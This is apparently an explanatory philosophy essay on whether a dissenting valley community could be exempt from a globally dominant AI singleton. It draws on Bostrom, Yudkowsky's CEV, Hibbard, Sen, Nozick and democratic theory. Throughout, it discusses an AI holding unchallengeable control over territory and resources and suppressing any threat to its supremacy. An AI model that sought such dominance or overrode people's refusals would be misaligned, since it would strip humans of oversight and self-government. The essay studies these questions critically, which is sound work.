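# Whether anyone can be exempt from the decisions of a globally dominant AI

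## What it would mean to be exempt from a dominant AI

Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) take seriously a world in which a single AI system has no rivals and controls the main features of life everywhere, including security, territory and the division of resources. They mostly discuss what such a system should aim at. A narrower question is whether people who refuse its rule can be exempt when most of humanity accepts it, and what exactly they would be exempt from.

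AI executives disagree publicly about whether people should hand decisions over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a common view inside the AI company Anthropic that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems, and quoted rival executives who reject it. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied the same day that people should surrender their free will to AI and wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". But even a fully democratic decision to hand over power would leave some people outvoted.

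One hypothetical case is a valley of 10,000 such people, with farms, a school, a clinic and a river that rises outside their borders. They refuse the AI's rule and ask it to leave them alone. They plan no attack on anyone and don't want to change how the rest of the world lives, so theirs is about as easy a case for exemption as there could be.

### A single power at the top

A world with one supreme power is usually called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a "single decision-making agency at the highest level". Under this definition, the agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territorial allocation. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could meet the definition. A dominant AI is a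 singleton run by a machine that no one can threaten or thwart.

The valley's border is a territorial allocation, so it exists only because the AI draws it or lets it stand. The AI's power to prevent threats constrains the valley more severely. Bostrom notes that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. By the same reasoning, if the valley could threaten the AI's supremacy, the AI would not be dominant. Small states have often kept their independence by making an invader's losses too heavy, but the valley's people cannot get their exemption that way. They cannot emigrate either. Bostrom lists emigration, invasion by neighbours and the example of better-run societies as things that limit the damage when a state goes bad, and he points out that none of them would work inside a bad singleton.

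A singleton need not control people's lives closely. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately maintain a range of different societies. (Archipelago proposals, for many self-governing communities under a few common rules, take that idea much further.) A machine singleton might even be "virtually undetectable" in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security. The people of the valley could live under such a system for decades without ever receiving an order from it.

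### What the AI would be aiming at

How a dominant AI treats the valley depends on its goal. Some proposals give it an idealized-value target, meaning that it pursues what people would want if they were better informed and more reflective, which may differ from what they now say they want. The best-known target of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is for box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was. CEV applies this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI models what people would choose if they "knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wish they were,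 and had grown up further together.

It then acts where those idealized wishes agree. In the example given by Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer statement of the idea, nearly everyone would, on reflection, want to stop an AI from turning them into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent the paperclips and leave the choice of toppings alone. In the 2004 account, a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled preference of 60%, and preventing something takes less consensus than bringing about something specific. By the time of publication, Yudkowsky was already unsure whether these weightings belonged in the starting design. He started from a collective wish rather than each person's own partly because he thought mistakes in an individual scheme would be permanent.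 *Position* (2026) calls CEV "volitional all the way down", meaning that no principle outranks the idealized wishes. The valley would therefore have a right to its own way of life only if those wishes include such a right.

### Whose wishes count, and who lives with the result

Any target of this kind needs an extrapolation base, the set of people whose wishes the AI idealizes and combines. For CEV, the base is every living human, including, according to Arbital, young children and uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI. They are included partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. Animals and the dead are not in the base, so the AI looks after their interests only as far as living humans would, on reflection, want it to.

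Anyone left out of the base, the group whose wishes the AI idealizes, would still be subject to the outcome. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* argues for adding animals and possible digital minds to the base, and illustrates the effect of exclusion with two deliberately bad variants. Under "men-CEV" the AI idealizes only the wishes of men, and under "CEO-CEV" only those of the chief executive whose laboratory built it. Women under men-CEV, and nearly everybody under CEO-CEV, would still live in the resulting world, but their interests would matter only to the extent that the men, or the executive, cared about them after ideal reflection.

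Conversely, an AI could idealize a tribe's wishes along with everyone else's and then leave the tribe's forest alone. There could also be beings it neither consults nor affects, because Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows many in one universe, provided they are too far apart for any causal contact.

| | Lives under the outcome | Exempt from the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| In the extrapolation base | A city dweller under CEV who accepts the AI's rule | An uncontacted tribe whose wishes the AI idealizes and whose forest it then leaves alone |
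| Outside the extrapolation base | A woman under men-CEV; a pig under ordinary CEV | A civilization too distant for any causal contact with Earth |

The people of the valley are asking to be in the tribe's position. If they object even to an AI modelling their minds, they are asking to be in the distant civilization's position without being far away. An AI that aims at people's idealized values might deny their request and still claim to have respected them, since their wishes went into its goal along with everyone else's. It could add that their refusal is only a decision, like Fred's request for box A, and that they would have accepted with better information.

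Suppose the people of the valley answer by taking their wishes out of the base. The computer scientist Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a design in which one can see what that would get them. One part of his system observes people and learns a model of the world. Surrogate agents talk with people individually. Another part acts, and it chooses its actions by scoring possible futures with what is, in simplified form, an average:

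U = (1/|D|) × Σ f(u_d), summed over every person d in D

Here D is the set of all humans, |D| is their number, and u_d is the value person d would assign to the future in question. The function f makes a gain for a badly dissatisfied person count for more than the same gain for a contented one. Each person has a weight of 1/|D|, so in a world of eight billion the valley's 10,000 people together have 1/800,000 of the total weight.

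Hibbard calls this design "collectivist and intrusive" and admits that it conflicts with his own somewhat libertarian instincts. As a possible remedy, he defines two levels of opting out. At level 1, a person does not interact with a surrogate agent, but the system still observes her and includes her values in the sum, though perhaps less accurately than other people's. At level 2, the system observes her only incidentally, for instance when she speaks with someone it is watching, and it leaves her values out of the sum. Hibbard acknowledges that a person at level 2 has no direct influence over what the AI does, and that her only protection is "compassion in the values of other humans".

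If the whole valley chose level 2, its people would gain a good deal of privacy. The influence they gave up would be only one part in 800,000, but f gave that influence the most weight when they were worst off, so they would lose that protection too. The part of the system that acts could still divert the river, and the sum would not include what anyone in the valley thought about it. Level 2 removes a person from the base but leaves them under the outcome, in the same cell of the table as a woman under men-CEV. Hibbard thought it likely that several superintelligent systems would exist and that people might choose which to join. They would not have that choice under a single system, which he says would have "absolute power over humanity".

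### Rules, effects and final authority

"Exempt" can mean at least three things here, and the valley could have one of them without the others.

Exemption from rules means that the AI issues no commands to the valley and enforces none on it. Exemptions from a tax or from military service work like this, and this is probably the kind of exemption most people would think of first. It may also be very easy for a dominant AI to grant. Bostrom's undetectable singleton issues hardly any commands to anyone. Yudkowsky, describing the sort of world he thought CEV might produce, imagined a small set of universal background rules that would work like features of nature rather than legal regulations. His example of a background rule already in force is that people age, weaken and die. Nobody can disobey a rule like that. An AI that changed how ageing works everywhere would change it in the valley too,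 without giving any orders there.

Exemption from effects means that the AI's actions leave the valley's circumstances no different from some stated baseline, which is a far larger demand than exemption from rules. If the AI issued no orders but dammed the river forty kilometres upstream, it would respect the valley's exemption from rules and violate its exemption from effects. The AI could also violate only the exemption from rules, by keeping the river, the climate and the price of imported medicine at their baseline levels while forbidding the valley to build a virus laboratory that no one there had ever thought of building.

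Exemption from final authority means that neither the AI nor the included, the people in the base who live under the outcome, can revoke or redraw the exemption. The valley could be free from rules and effects for two hundred years and still lack this, just as a tenant may live undisturbed for a lifetime in a house whose owner could have ended the lease at any time. This sense of exemption is the hardest to reconcile with Bostrom's definition, because an AI that cannot redraw the valley's border has slightly less control over territory than a singleton is supposed to have. Whether such an AI is dominant depends on why it cannot. If an outside force prevents it, the AI is not dominant. If its own goals rule out touching the border, no rival threatens the AI and it may still be dominant, but the valley's safety then depends on those goals not changing.

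### The choice of baseline

An exemption from the AI's effects has no definite meaning until someone specifies a baseline, meaning the circumstances that the AI must not change. Any complaint that the AI has harmed the valley also needs a baseline. Three obvious candidates are life before the AI, life in a world where nobody had built it, and an equal share of what now exists.

Life before the AI is the easiest baseline to establish. The valley's people can record their harvests, the river's flow, the prices they paid and their illnesses in the last year before the AI took control. But over the next fifty years they would probably have acquired new medicines and trading partners under any government, and an AI that kept restoring the recorded conditions would deprive them of these gains.

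The comparison with a world where nobody built the AI allows for change, but it relies on a history that no one can observe. That history might include a cure for the most common cancer in the valley, or a war that killed everybody there. If it included the war, the AI could treat the valley's actual residents very badly and still leave them better off than the baseline. Such a war is plausible, since one of Bostrom's main arguments for a singleton is that it could prevent arms races that end in enormous destruction or extinction. The AI would probably be better placed than anyone else to estimate what would have happened without it, but it would be using that estimate to judge its own conduct.

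An equal share takes no account of history. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so in a world of eight billion, 10,000 people would be due about 186 square kilometres. If they lived in a valley of 1,000 square kilometres, they would have to give up about four-fifths of it, while people in a crowded valley would gain land. On this baseline, an AI could also wrong the valley's people without touching the valley, by multiplying everyone else's wealth and leaving theirs unchanged. A commenter on Arbital's page raises a similar problem about a person who becomes dictator of the world tomorrow and wants to behave decently. The commenter thinks people would justifiably object whether the dictator divided all resources equally among the living or did nothing.

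The choice of baseline can determine whether an exemption has held. Suppose the AI eradicates malaria worldwide, so the valley's mosquitoes stop carrying it too. If the baseline is life before the AI, the valley's exemption from effects has failed because its circumstances have changed, even if most residents are pleased. If the baseline is a world where nobody built the AI, the answer depends on whether human doctors would have eradicated the disease by then. If the baseline is an equal share of land and goods, the end of malaria has almost no bearing on whether the exemption has held.

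## The case that no one can be exempt

Even if the AI is willing to leave the valley alone and everyone agrees on a baseline, a sceptic could still reply that the AI cannot exempt the valley from its decisions. On this view, an agent that controls everything decides how the valley lives even when it chooses to leave the valley alone. Similarly, a ship's captain, however kind, cannot leave a passenger out of the voyage while the passenger is still on board.

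Three arguments lead to this conclusion. They start from different premises, so refuting one of them leaves the others standing.

### The allocation argument

The shortest argument comes almost directly from Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

1. A dominant AI effectively controls who holds land, water and other resources everywhere, including in the valley.
2. An agent that controls who holds a thing, and leaves it with its present holder, has decided that this holder shall have it.
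3. So the valley's people have their land and water because the AI has decided that they shall.
4. People who hold what they have by an agent's decision are not exempt from that agent.
5. So the valley's people are not exempt from the AI, and neither is anyone else.

In the present world, premise 1 would be false of any agent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a defence of the minimal state, Nozick (1974) objected to the phrase "distributive justice" because it suggests that somebody hands out the shares. He wrote that "there is no central distribution". People get things from one another by exchange or gift, and nobody distributes wealth, just as nobody distributes husbands and wives. A dominant AI would change this, because it could reassign everything. But Nozick's point was that no person or group is entitled to control all resources, and the AI might control them without being entitled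 to. In his theory, a holding is just if the holder acquired it fairly from nature or from a previous rightful owner. The valley's farmers would therefore own their fields because of what they and their grandparents did, whatever the AI could do.

That affects who has a right to the fields, but premise 2 is about who decides. The premise is probably true for anything that outsiders want. If a mining company from outside wants the valley's copper, the AI must either stop the company or let it in, and either way it settles who gets the copper. One reason to doubt the premise is that a burglar strong enough to empty every house in a street doesn't give a family its furniture by walking past their house. But the burglar can leave the family alone, while the AI can't stay out of a dispute over the copper.

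Premise 4 is much weaker. A monastery that pays no property tax is exempt from that tax, even though the legislature that granted the exemption could repeal it next year. It lacks only an exemption from the legislature's final authority. If premise 4 were true, nobody would ever have been exempt from any tax or from military service, because some authority always granted the exemption and could have refused.

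### Being affected and being subject

The allocation argument also depends on treating being affected by a decision as the same thing as being subject to it, a distinction democratic theorists draw when they ask who should have a vote on a law. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) describes two classic answers. The all-affected principle gives a vote to everyone whose interests the law affects, and the all-subjected principle gives one to everyone who is subject to the law. Farmers downstream of a foreign dam are affected by the laws of the country that built it, but they don't have to obey them. Similarly, the AI's effects on the valley would not, by themselves, give it authority there.

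Goodin and Arrhenius find serious difficulties even in the best account of what it is to be subject to a law, and suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected one. The suggestion would not close the gap between the two, since people could still be affected without being subject, but it does make the valley's border less important. Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle Adieu*, argues that physical nearness was only ever a proxy for other things that matter morally, and that it has become a poor one. An AI could strictly respect a border while the people behind it remained both affected by the AI's decisions and subject to them.

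Neither principle gives the people of the valley what they want. Goodin argued in 2007 that a consistent all-affected principle would give a vote to everyone a decision might possibly affect, which for a dominant AI means everybody. CEV partly meets that demand, because it counts the wishes of every living person. But the people of the valley want the AI to have no authority over them, and a vote would not give them that, because citizens who are outvoted are still subject to the government they voted against.

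It may also take very little to be subject to a power. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh holds that a state's border laws subject foreigners to coercion, and that foreigners should therefore have a say in them. His *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), a reply to David Miller, distinguishes three ways in which a state coerces people. Its officers use force on them, it threatens them with punishment by law, and it legally authorizes officers who stand ready to use force if needed. The third kind doesn't have to be announced, so a secret directive would be enough. Abizadeh gives the example of a happy servant who is subject to her enlightened master's power even though he never touches her. He leaves her plenty of good options, and she has no wish to leave his protection, but she would face corporal punishment if she tried.

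The people of the valley could be in the servant's position. To remain dominant, even an AI that nobody notices must be ready to stop any threat to its supremacy. So everyone in its domain is subject to at least one rule, which is that they may not threaten the AI. The valley's people have no plans to break that rule, just as the servant has no plans to leave.

Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, distinguishes coercing people from preventing them from doing something, and argues that prevention need not undermine their autonomy or entitle them to a vote. One of his cases, as Abizadeh recounts it, is a Scottish landowner who threatens to have anyone shot who sets foot on his remote island, where almost nobody wants to go. In the same way, an AI that only stopped the valley from building a virus laboratory would leave its people free to do nearly everything they might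 want, and one might hesitate to say that it ruled them. Abizadeh answers that he is no more likely to commit a murder than to land on the island, yet the law against murder still subjects him to coercion. He also borrows a point from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that if people lost freedom only when they were kept from something they actually wanted, they could become freer by wanting less. This is a serious worry about an AI that may be able to influence what people want.

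*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, another critique of Abizadeh, sets a narrower test, under which state coercion needs democratic legitimation only for people who are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. Many would-be immigrants could fail that test because they can go home. The people of the valley easily meet it. They never agreed to the AI's supremacy, they have nowhere else to go, and Bostrom thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable once formed. Of these positions, only Miller's offers much support for the claim that they are outside the AI's authority, and only while the AI does no more than prevent a few things. Even then, it seems more accurate to say that they are subject to the AI in one respect, though a single prohibition is far less than government.

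People who try to avoid AI today mostly encounter its effects, and seldom anyone's commands. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, written for the research institute Data & Society, thinks the two usual ways of limiting data collection are false choices. The first is for an app to collect very little data and let users switch off certain settings, and the second is for people to stop using the app. Companies can fill the gaps with data from other apps, so someone who turns off location tracking on social media may still reveal her location to a ride-hailing service. Nobody ordered her to own a smartphone, but if she gives it up, she may lose touch with her community. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, points out that software that carries, filters and ranks messages is now part of almost all social relations, including those conducted by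 email, and that it governs people by pre-empting and nudging them as well as by coercion.

Kane writes that fully opting out "seems impossible", but she also finds people pushing back. Some hold phone-free gatherings, and rideshare drivers in California have begun to organize against self-driving cars and press for regulation. The comparison with the valley fails here, because the drivers can appeal to a government with power over the companies, and a dissatisfied user can sometimes find a rival product. A dominant AI has no rivals, and nobody has power over it. The valley might be better off in another respect. A company that earns money from each user has a reason to make refusal awkward, but a dominant AI needs no customers and could run a paper postal service for people who want nothing to do with its network.

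### The omission argument

The second argument for the sceptic's view starts from how easily the AI could help, and it does not depend on who holds the land.

1. A dominant AI could change almost anything in the valley at almost no cost, and it knows this.
2. An agent that knowingly leaves a thing as it is, when it could easily change it, is responsible for the thing's staying that way.
3. To be responsible for how a thing stays is to have decided it.
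4. So the AI decides how the valley lives, whether it acts or abstains.
5. So the AI cannot exempt the valley from its decisions by abstaining.

Suppose a girl in the valley has bacterial meningitis and the clinic has run out of antibiotics. The AI could deliver the right drug within an hour. A human bystander might plead ignorance, expense or danger, but the AI has none of these excuses. If the girl dies, it would be strange to say that the AI had nothing to do with her death.

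An agent can be responsible for harm it causes indirectly. *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) considers a government that deliberately adopts fiscal and monetary policies it knows will cause unemployment. Thousands of people lose their jobs, and Pattanaik and Xu are inclined to say that the government imposed the resulting lack of income on them, although it dismissed nobody. The same judgement would apply if the AI's policies for the rest of the world ruined the valley's wool trade. But the government's policies caused the unemployment, whereas an AI that does nothing about meningitis has not made anyone ill.

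Many moral philosophers think that doing harm is usually worse than allowing it, and that the difference matters a great deal. But allowing harm can still be seriously wrong, as when a passer-by lets a child drown in a shallow pond. So it is reasonable to accept premise 2 and hold the AI responsible for harm it could easily have prevented.

Premise 3 does not follow. Suppose a surgeon's adult patient refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons and dies. The surgeon could have saved him by force, and she has to answer for her decision not to. But she was deciding whether to override him, while the decision about the transfusion was his. If these were the same decision, a surgeon who honours a refusal would exercise as much authority over her patient as one who straps him to the table. Likewise, the people in the valley decide whether to refuse the AI's medicine, and the AI decides whether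 to override their refusal.

This reply works only if someone has actually refused. The girl with meningitis may be six years old and may never have refused anything. Or suppose the AI alone knows that the slope above the village will collapse in the spring. If it says nothing, it isn't respecting the villagers' choice, because they don't know they have one. They could ask in advance for no warnings of any kind, but they would be agreeing to risks they couldn't picture. In cases like these, the AI does decide what happens to people in the valley, and the omission argument is strongest.

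The line between doing and allowing would also become harder to draw the longer the AI was in charge. If it has calmed the storms off the coast for fifty years and then stops, one could say it is letting the weather take its course or withdrawing a protection that people relied on when they built their houses. If its reservoirs loosened the slope above the village, it helped cause the landslide.

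### The overlap argument

A third argument grants that the AI could exempt one group, and denies that it could offer the same terms to everybody.

1. To exempt a group is to guarantee that certain outcomes will go the way the group prefers.
2. If the AI exempts one group on principle, it must offer the same guarantee to other groups in the same position.
3. Guarantees to several groups can contradict one another, or contradict a preference that everyone shares.
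4. The AI cannot keep contradictory guarantees.
5. So the AI cannot offer exemption as a general principle.

Support for premise 3 comes from social choice theory, which studies how to get from many people's preferences to a single decision. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from the complaint that majority decisions are illiberal and proved something more general. Take any rule that looks at how each person ranks the possible outcomes, where an outcome is a complete description of the state of society, and then selects at least one outcome. Sen asked whether such a rule could meet three conditions:

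- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers outcome x to outcome y, the rule does not select y when x is available.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have some pair of outcomes over which their own preference prevails. If such a person prefers x to y, the rule does not select y when x is available, and if she prefers y to x, it does not select x when y is available.

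No rule meets all three. Sen's example, which Pattanaik and Xu retell, involves one copy of a book and two people, here called the enthusiast and the objector. The enthusiast thinks the book is excellent and would most like the objector to read it. The objector thinks nobody should read it, but would rather read it himself than have the enthusiast read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
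| Enthusiast | Objector reads it | Enthusiast reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Objector | Nobody reads it | Objector reads it | Enthusiast reads it |

Suppose the enthusiast and the objector each have the right to decide whether they read the book themselves. The enthusiast would rather read it than have nobody read it, so the rule can't select "nobody reads it". The objector would rather have nobody read it than read it himself, so the rule can't select "objector reads it". That leaves only "enthusiast reads it", which the Pareto principle excludes because both of them would rather the objector read it. The rule therefore has no outcome left to select.

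An AI with CEV as its goal is especially vulnerable to this result because it acts where people's idealized wishes agree, which commits it to something close to the Pareto principle. If it also guaranteed each group control over its own affairs, every option could be forbidden. This problem arises when people care a great deal about how others live, and they very likely would. Many outsiders would want the valley to vaccinate its children, and some people in the valley would grieve over what the outsiders were doing to themselves.

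Guarantees can conflict even without the Pareto principle, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1974. His example can be adapted to two enclaves, the valley and a village on the ridge above it, founded by people who left the valley after a quarrel. Each community decides whether to paint its own houses white (W) or yellow (Y). The valley's residents want the colours to match, as a sign that the quarrel is over, and the ridge's residents want them to differ. There are four possible outcomes, such as WY, in which the valley is white and the ridge is yellow.

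Now suppose the AI promises that whenever two outcomes differ only in the colour of one community's houses, that community's preference will prevail. Four comparisons follow:

- WW beats YW. Only the valley's colour differs, and the valley prefers to match.
- YW beats YY. Only the ridge's colour differs, and the ridge prefers to differ.
- YY beats WY. Only the valley's colour differs, and the valley prefers to match.
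- WY beats WW. Only the ridge's colour differs, and the ridge prefers to differ.

So WW beats YW, which beats YY, which beats WY, which beats WW. Every outcome loses to another one, so the AI can't select any of them without breaking a promise. If the valley just liked white and the ridge just liked yellow, WY would beat the two outcomes that differ from it in one colour, and there would be no cycle. The guarantees conflict because each community cares how its colour compares with the other's, and neither controls that alone.

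### Rights that come before the choice

Sen's early critics disputed his definition of liberty rather than his proof. In his reply to two of them, Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham, Sen noted that they did not question the theorem's validity but denied that his condition captured liberalism. Nozick made the objection that matters most for the valley. He thought Sen was wrong to treat a right as the power to decide which of two complete outcomes ranks higher for society. In his view, "the exercise of these rights fixes some features of the world," and social choice then takes place among the possibilities that remain. If Nozick has a right to live in New York or in Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, the alternatives in which he lives in New York are no longer open to social choice.

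With rights of this kind, the valley paints its houses white, the ridge paints its houses yellow, and the AI arranges the rest of the world around the result. The valley is disappointed, but it still chose the colour of its own houses. This reply rejects premise 1 of the overlap argument, since an exemption can guarantee people their own choices without guaranteeing outcomes. It is also compatible with giving everyone a voice. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) argues that an ideal democracy could give the vote to an unlimited range of people but should still limit what they may vote on. An AI could likewise take account of everyone's wishes on most matters, but only the valley's wishes on the colour of the valley's houses.

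Economists including Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (*Individual Rights Revisited*, 1992) developed this idea mathematically using game forms. A game form lists the participants, the actions open to each of them, and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not the participants' preferences. On this approach, a right is the freedom to choose among one's permitted actions while others keep to theirs.

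Game forms make it possible to work out which guarantees an AI could honour together. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, describes a group's power by the sets of outcomes that it can force, whatever everyone else does. By choosing its paint, the valley can force the outcome into {WW, WY} or into {YW, YY}. The ridge can force it into {WW, YW} or into {WY, YY}. Peleg proves that, for powers of this general kind, some procedure gives every group exactly its assigned powers if and only if two conditions hold:

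- If a group can force the outcome into a set B, it can force it into any larger set that contains B.
- If a group can force the outcome into B₁, and another group with no members in common can force it into B₂, the two together can force it into B₁ ∩ B₂, the outcomes that the sets share.

B₁ and B₂ must share at least one outcome, since no group can force an outcome that doesn't exist. The powers over paint meet this requirement. If the valley forces {WW, WY} and the ridge forces {WY, YY}, for example, they share WY, and the other three combinations also share an outcome. But if the AI promises the valley a match, {WW, YY}, and the ridge a contrast, {WY, YW}, no procedure could keep both promises, because the two sets have no outcome in common. The overlap argument is correct about guarantees like these, but it fails for guarantees that cover only what each community does with its own houses.

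Pattanaik and Xu give an example with shirts that also counts against letting an AI work out what people would choose. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. One would like to match and the other to differ, and neither knows what the other prefers. If both try to avoid their own worst outcome, both wear white. The person who wanted to differ would have preferred to wear blue, so the result violates Sen's condition, although he chose his shirt freely. If both instead aim for their best outcome, one wears white and the other blue. Their preferences are the same in both cases and only their boldness differs, so a rule that goes straight from preferences to outcomes can't reflect the difference. An AI that calculated the valley's colour from the residents' wishes would replace their choice with an estimate, perhaps a good one, but they have the right only if they actually choose the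 paint.

No arrangement of colours is stable, because one community always wishes it had chosen differently, and with unlimited paint they could go on repainting for ever. Peleg recognizes this as the game of matching pennies and says that game theorists see no paradox in it. If each community tosses a fair coin to choose its colour, they match half the time and neither can do better by changing its method. But if the ridge community can see the valley community's colour before painting, it can always make the colours differ, which it could not do when both painted at once. An AI that decided only who painted first could therefore choose the winner without denying either community its choice of colour.

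The procedure in Nozick's reply is coherent but can be wasteful. Peleg notes that in a game form where two people can each block the same outcome, there are preferences under which everyone's best response leads to an outcome they all like less than another. Defining freedom as security from another's arbitrary power, as republican theorists such as Philip Pettit do, doesn't help either. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, shows that this kind of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and runs into its own version of the paradox.

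Lists of permitted actions can also miss part of what makes an exemption worth having. Pattanaik and Xu, although sympathetic to game forms, point out that an employer may generally dismiss a worker but may not dismiss him because he is a Muslim, so the right to practise a religion depends partly on other people's motives. Similarly, a list that permitted dams would not distinguish between the AI damming the valley's river because a city needed electricity and damming it because the valley had refused its rule. Both would harm the valley, but the second would also punish it for using its exemption.

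Someone also has to decide which features of the world each community may control. It is easy to let a community choose its house paint, but harder to say who controls a river that runs through three communities. Nozick thinks people have rights before any state exists, while Peleg treats a list of rights as a product of past politics that legislators may amend. Under a dominant AI the practical difference may be small, because even a right that is older than the AI protects a community only as long as the AI respects it.

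### What the valley could still have

The allocation argument rules out exemption from final authority unless the AI's own goals forbid it to reassign the valley's land. Otherwise, the valley is in the same position as the monastery, except that it has no courts or elections to turn to. Under this argument, the valley could still be exempt from every rule except the one against threatening the AI.

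The omission argument counts only against exemption from effects, and only on some baselines. If the baseline is life before the AI, the AI has not changed the girl's circumstances when her meningitis runs the same course it would have run the year before the AI took control. On an equal-share baseline, she was due part of the world's medicine, so she is not exempt if the AI fails to deliver it.

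The overlap argument rules out offering everyone exemption from the effects of the AI's decisions, because people's circumstances depend on one another. The AI can't promise a city electricity from a new dam and also promise the valley that its river won't be dammed. It might be able to exempt the valley's 10,000 people if everyone else gave way, but it couldn't exempt a billion people on the same terms. Exemption from rules can cover far more people, because each community can make its own rules about paint without limiting what the others decide.

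Any restriction on reassigning the valley's land would have to be in place before the AI became dominant, because afterwards nobody could make the AI accept it.

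## The choice between guaranteeing exemption in advance and leaving it to the AI's verdict

The designers of a dominant AI would therefore have to decide, before they switched it on, whether to write the valley's exemption into its goal or to let the AI work out whether humanity, on reflection, would want the valley exempt. Yudkowsky defended the second option in 2004, arguing that CEV may produce an exemption but that its designers shouldn't put one in at the start. Thomas Cederborg, a later critic who studies which goals people should give a powerful AI, thinks leaving the decision to the AI would put almost everyone in serious danger.

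### The one-way hatch

The obvious alternative to CEV is an AI that works out each person's idealized wishes separately and gives each person what he or she would want. Yudkowsky thought humanity might do well to end up with such an arrangement, but that it would be a mistake to start with it. His argument has five steps:

1. The people who write the first version will make mistakes, including mistakes in the rules that divide people into individuals and settle how they affect one another.
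2. A process that combines everyone's wishes can rewrite those rules. It can even replace itself with individual self-rule.
3. A process that serves each person's wishes separately cannot rewrite them, because no single person's wishes govern the rules between people.
4. So humanity can go from a collective start to individual self-rule, but not back again.
5. So a cautious designer starts with the collective process.

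He calls this "a one-way hatch" and told one questioner that he would favour an individual start if the hatch opened in the other direction. His argument for a collective start is therefore that it keeps options open, which doesn't depend on majorities being wise.

Step 3 is too strong, because people can give up a guarantee that belongs to them. If the people of the valley decided after fifty years to join everyone else, they could tell the AI. But they couldn't fix a badly written guarantee that someone else refused to give up. Suppose the designers had promised every community the volume of river water it used in the AI's first year, and the river later shrank by half. The community furthest upstream could insist on its full volume forever, and nobody could change the rule.

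Step 2 also offers the valley less than it seems to. A collective process moves to individual self-rule only if the combined wishes favour it, so the valley can leave the collective process only if enough outsiders would, on reflection, let it. Starting with a collective process can also close off options. Yudkowsky accepted that a majority might rewrite the process to exclude a minority, and the minority would then have no way back in.

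### Who counts as an individual

Yudkowsky also doubted that programmers could say in advance who the individuals are. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult. The plan to grow up comes from its genes and its parents, so an AI that idealized only the baby's own wishes might turn it into a vastly more capable infant. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might likewise have no wish to be rescued. A later civilization might let such minds go their own way, or it might require every child to grow up before choosing anything else. Yudkowsky thought that starting from each individual's wishes would settle this question by accident, before anyone had thought it through.

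Each birth in the valley would raise the question of who holds the guarantee. If it belongs to each person, the AI has to deal with the child directly, bypassing the parents. If it belongs to the valley as a whole, the child grows up on terms that other people chose, and the AI needs a rule for what to do if she asks it at fifteen to help her leave.

Yudkowsky also doubted the ideal of never affecting people without their consent. He had once wanted to rule out even the smallest such effect, but by 2004 he had come to think that "the possibility of occasional nonconsensual effect" was basic to human existence, and that removing it would destroy a good deal of human nature, some of it worth keeping. He wondered whether people ought to have to pay some attention to the course of humankind, "lest the majority someday bite", even if they would rather hole up in a cave without fear.

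The valley looks a lot like that cave, but its people don't want to escape each other. They will go on marrying, quarrelling and keeping noisy dogs, affecting one another without consent every day. People can argue with a bad neighbour, avoid him or annoy him in return. They could do none of this to a dominant AI, so a defence of ordinary human friction gives them little reason to accept the AI's rule.

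### Rovner's objection

CEV might also go badly because most people turn out to be selfish even after ideal reflection. Yudkowsky imagined that only 20% of humanity cared about fairness. The other 80% might then approve a rule letting people do anything they like with their own computers, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The 80% would lose nothing under this rule. They might also vote to disenfranchise the 20%, and he called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

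Weightings that made it easier to block something than to do it would have given the 20% some protection, but he came to doubt them. He worried that if every change to the process needed a compromise, humanity might never get rid of a bad rule about compromise, so a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the process outright. That power would also let the majority remove whatever protection the valley had.

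Christian Rovner, a reader whose questions Yudkowsky printed with his answers, was uncomfortable that the design didn't exclude such outcomes. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from people who believe in it, because the right isn't recorded anywhere else. He added that if most people on reflection didn't believe in it, their view might win. He asked whether Rovner wanted to give a small minority's belief in such a right power over him. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves."

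The people of the valley are asking for almost exactly this. Yudkowsky replied that designing the AI to give people such power would mean choosing individual self-rule on everyone's behalf in advance. When Rovner protested that libertarians don't impose their will on others, Yudkowsky urged him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. He admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a process that allows coercion, but he wasn't sure that it is correct.

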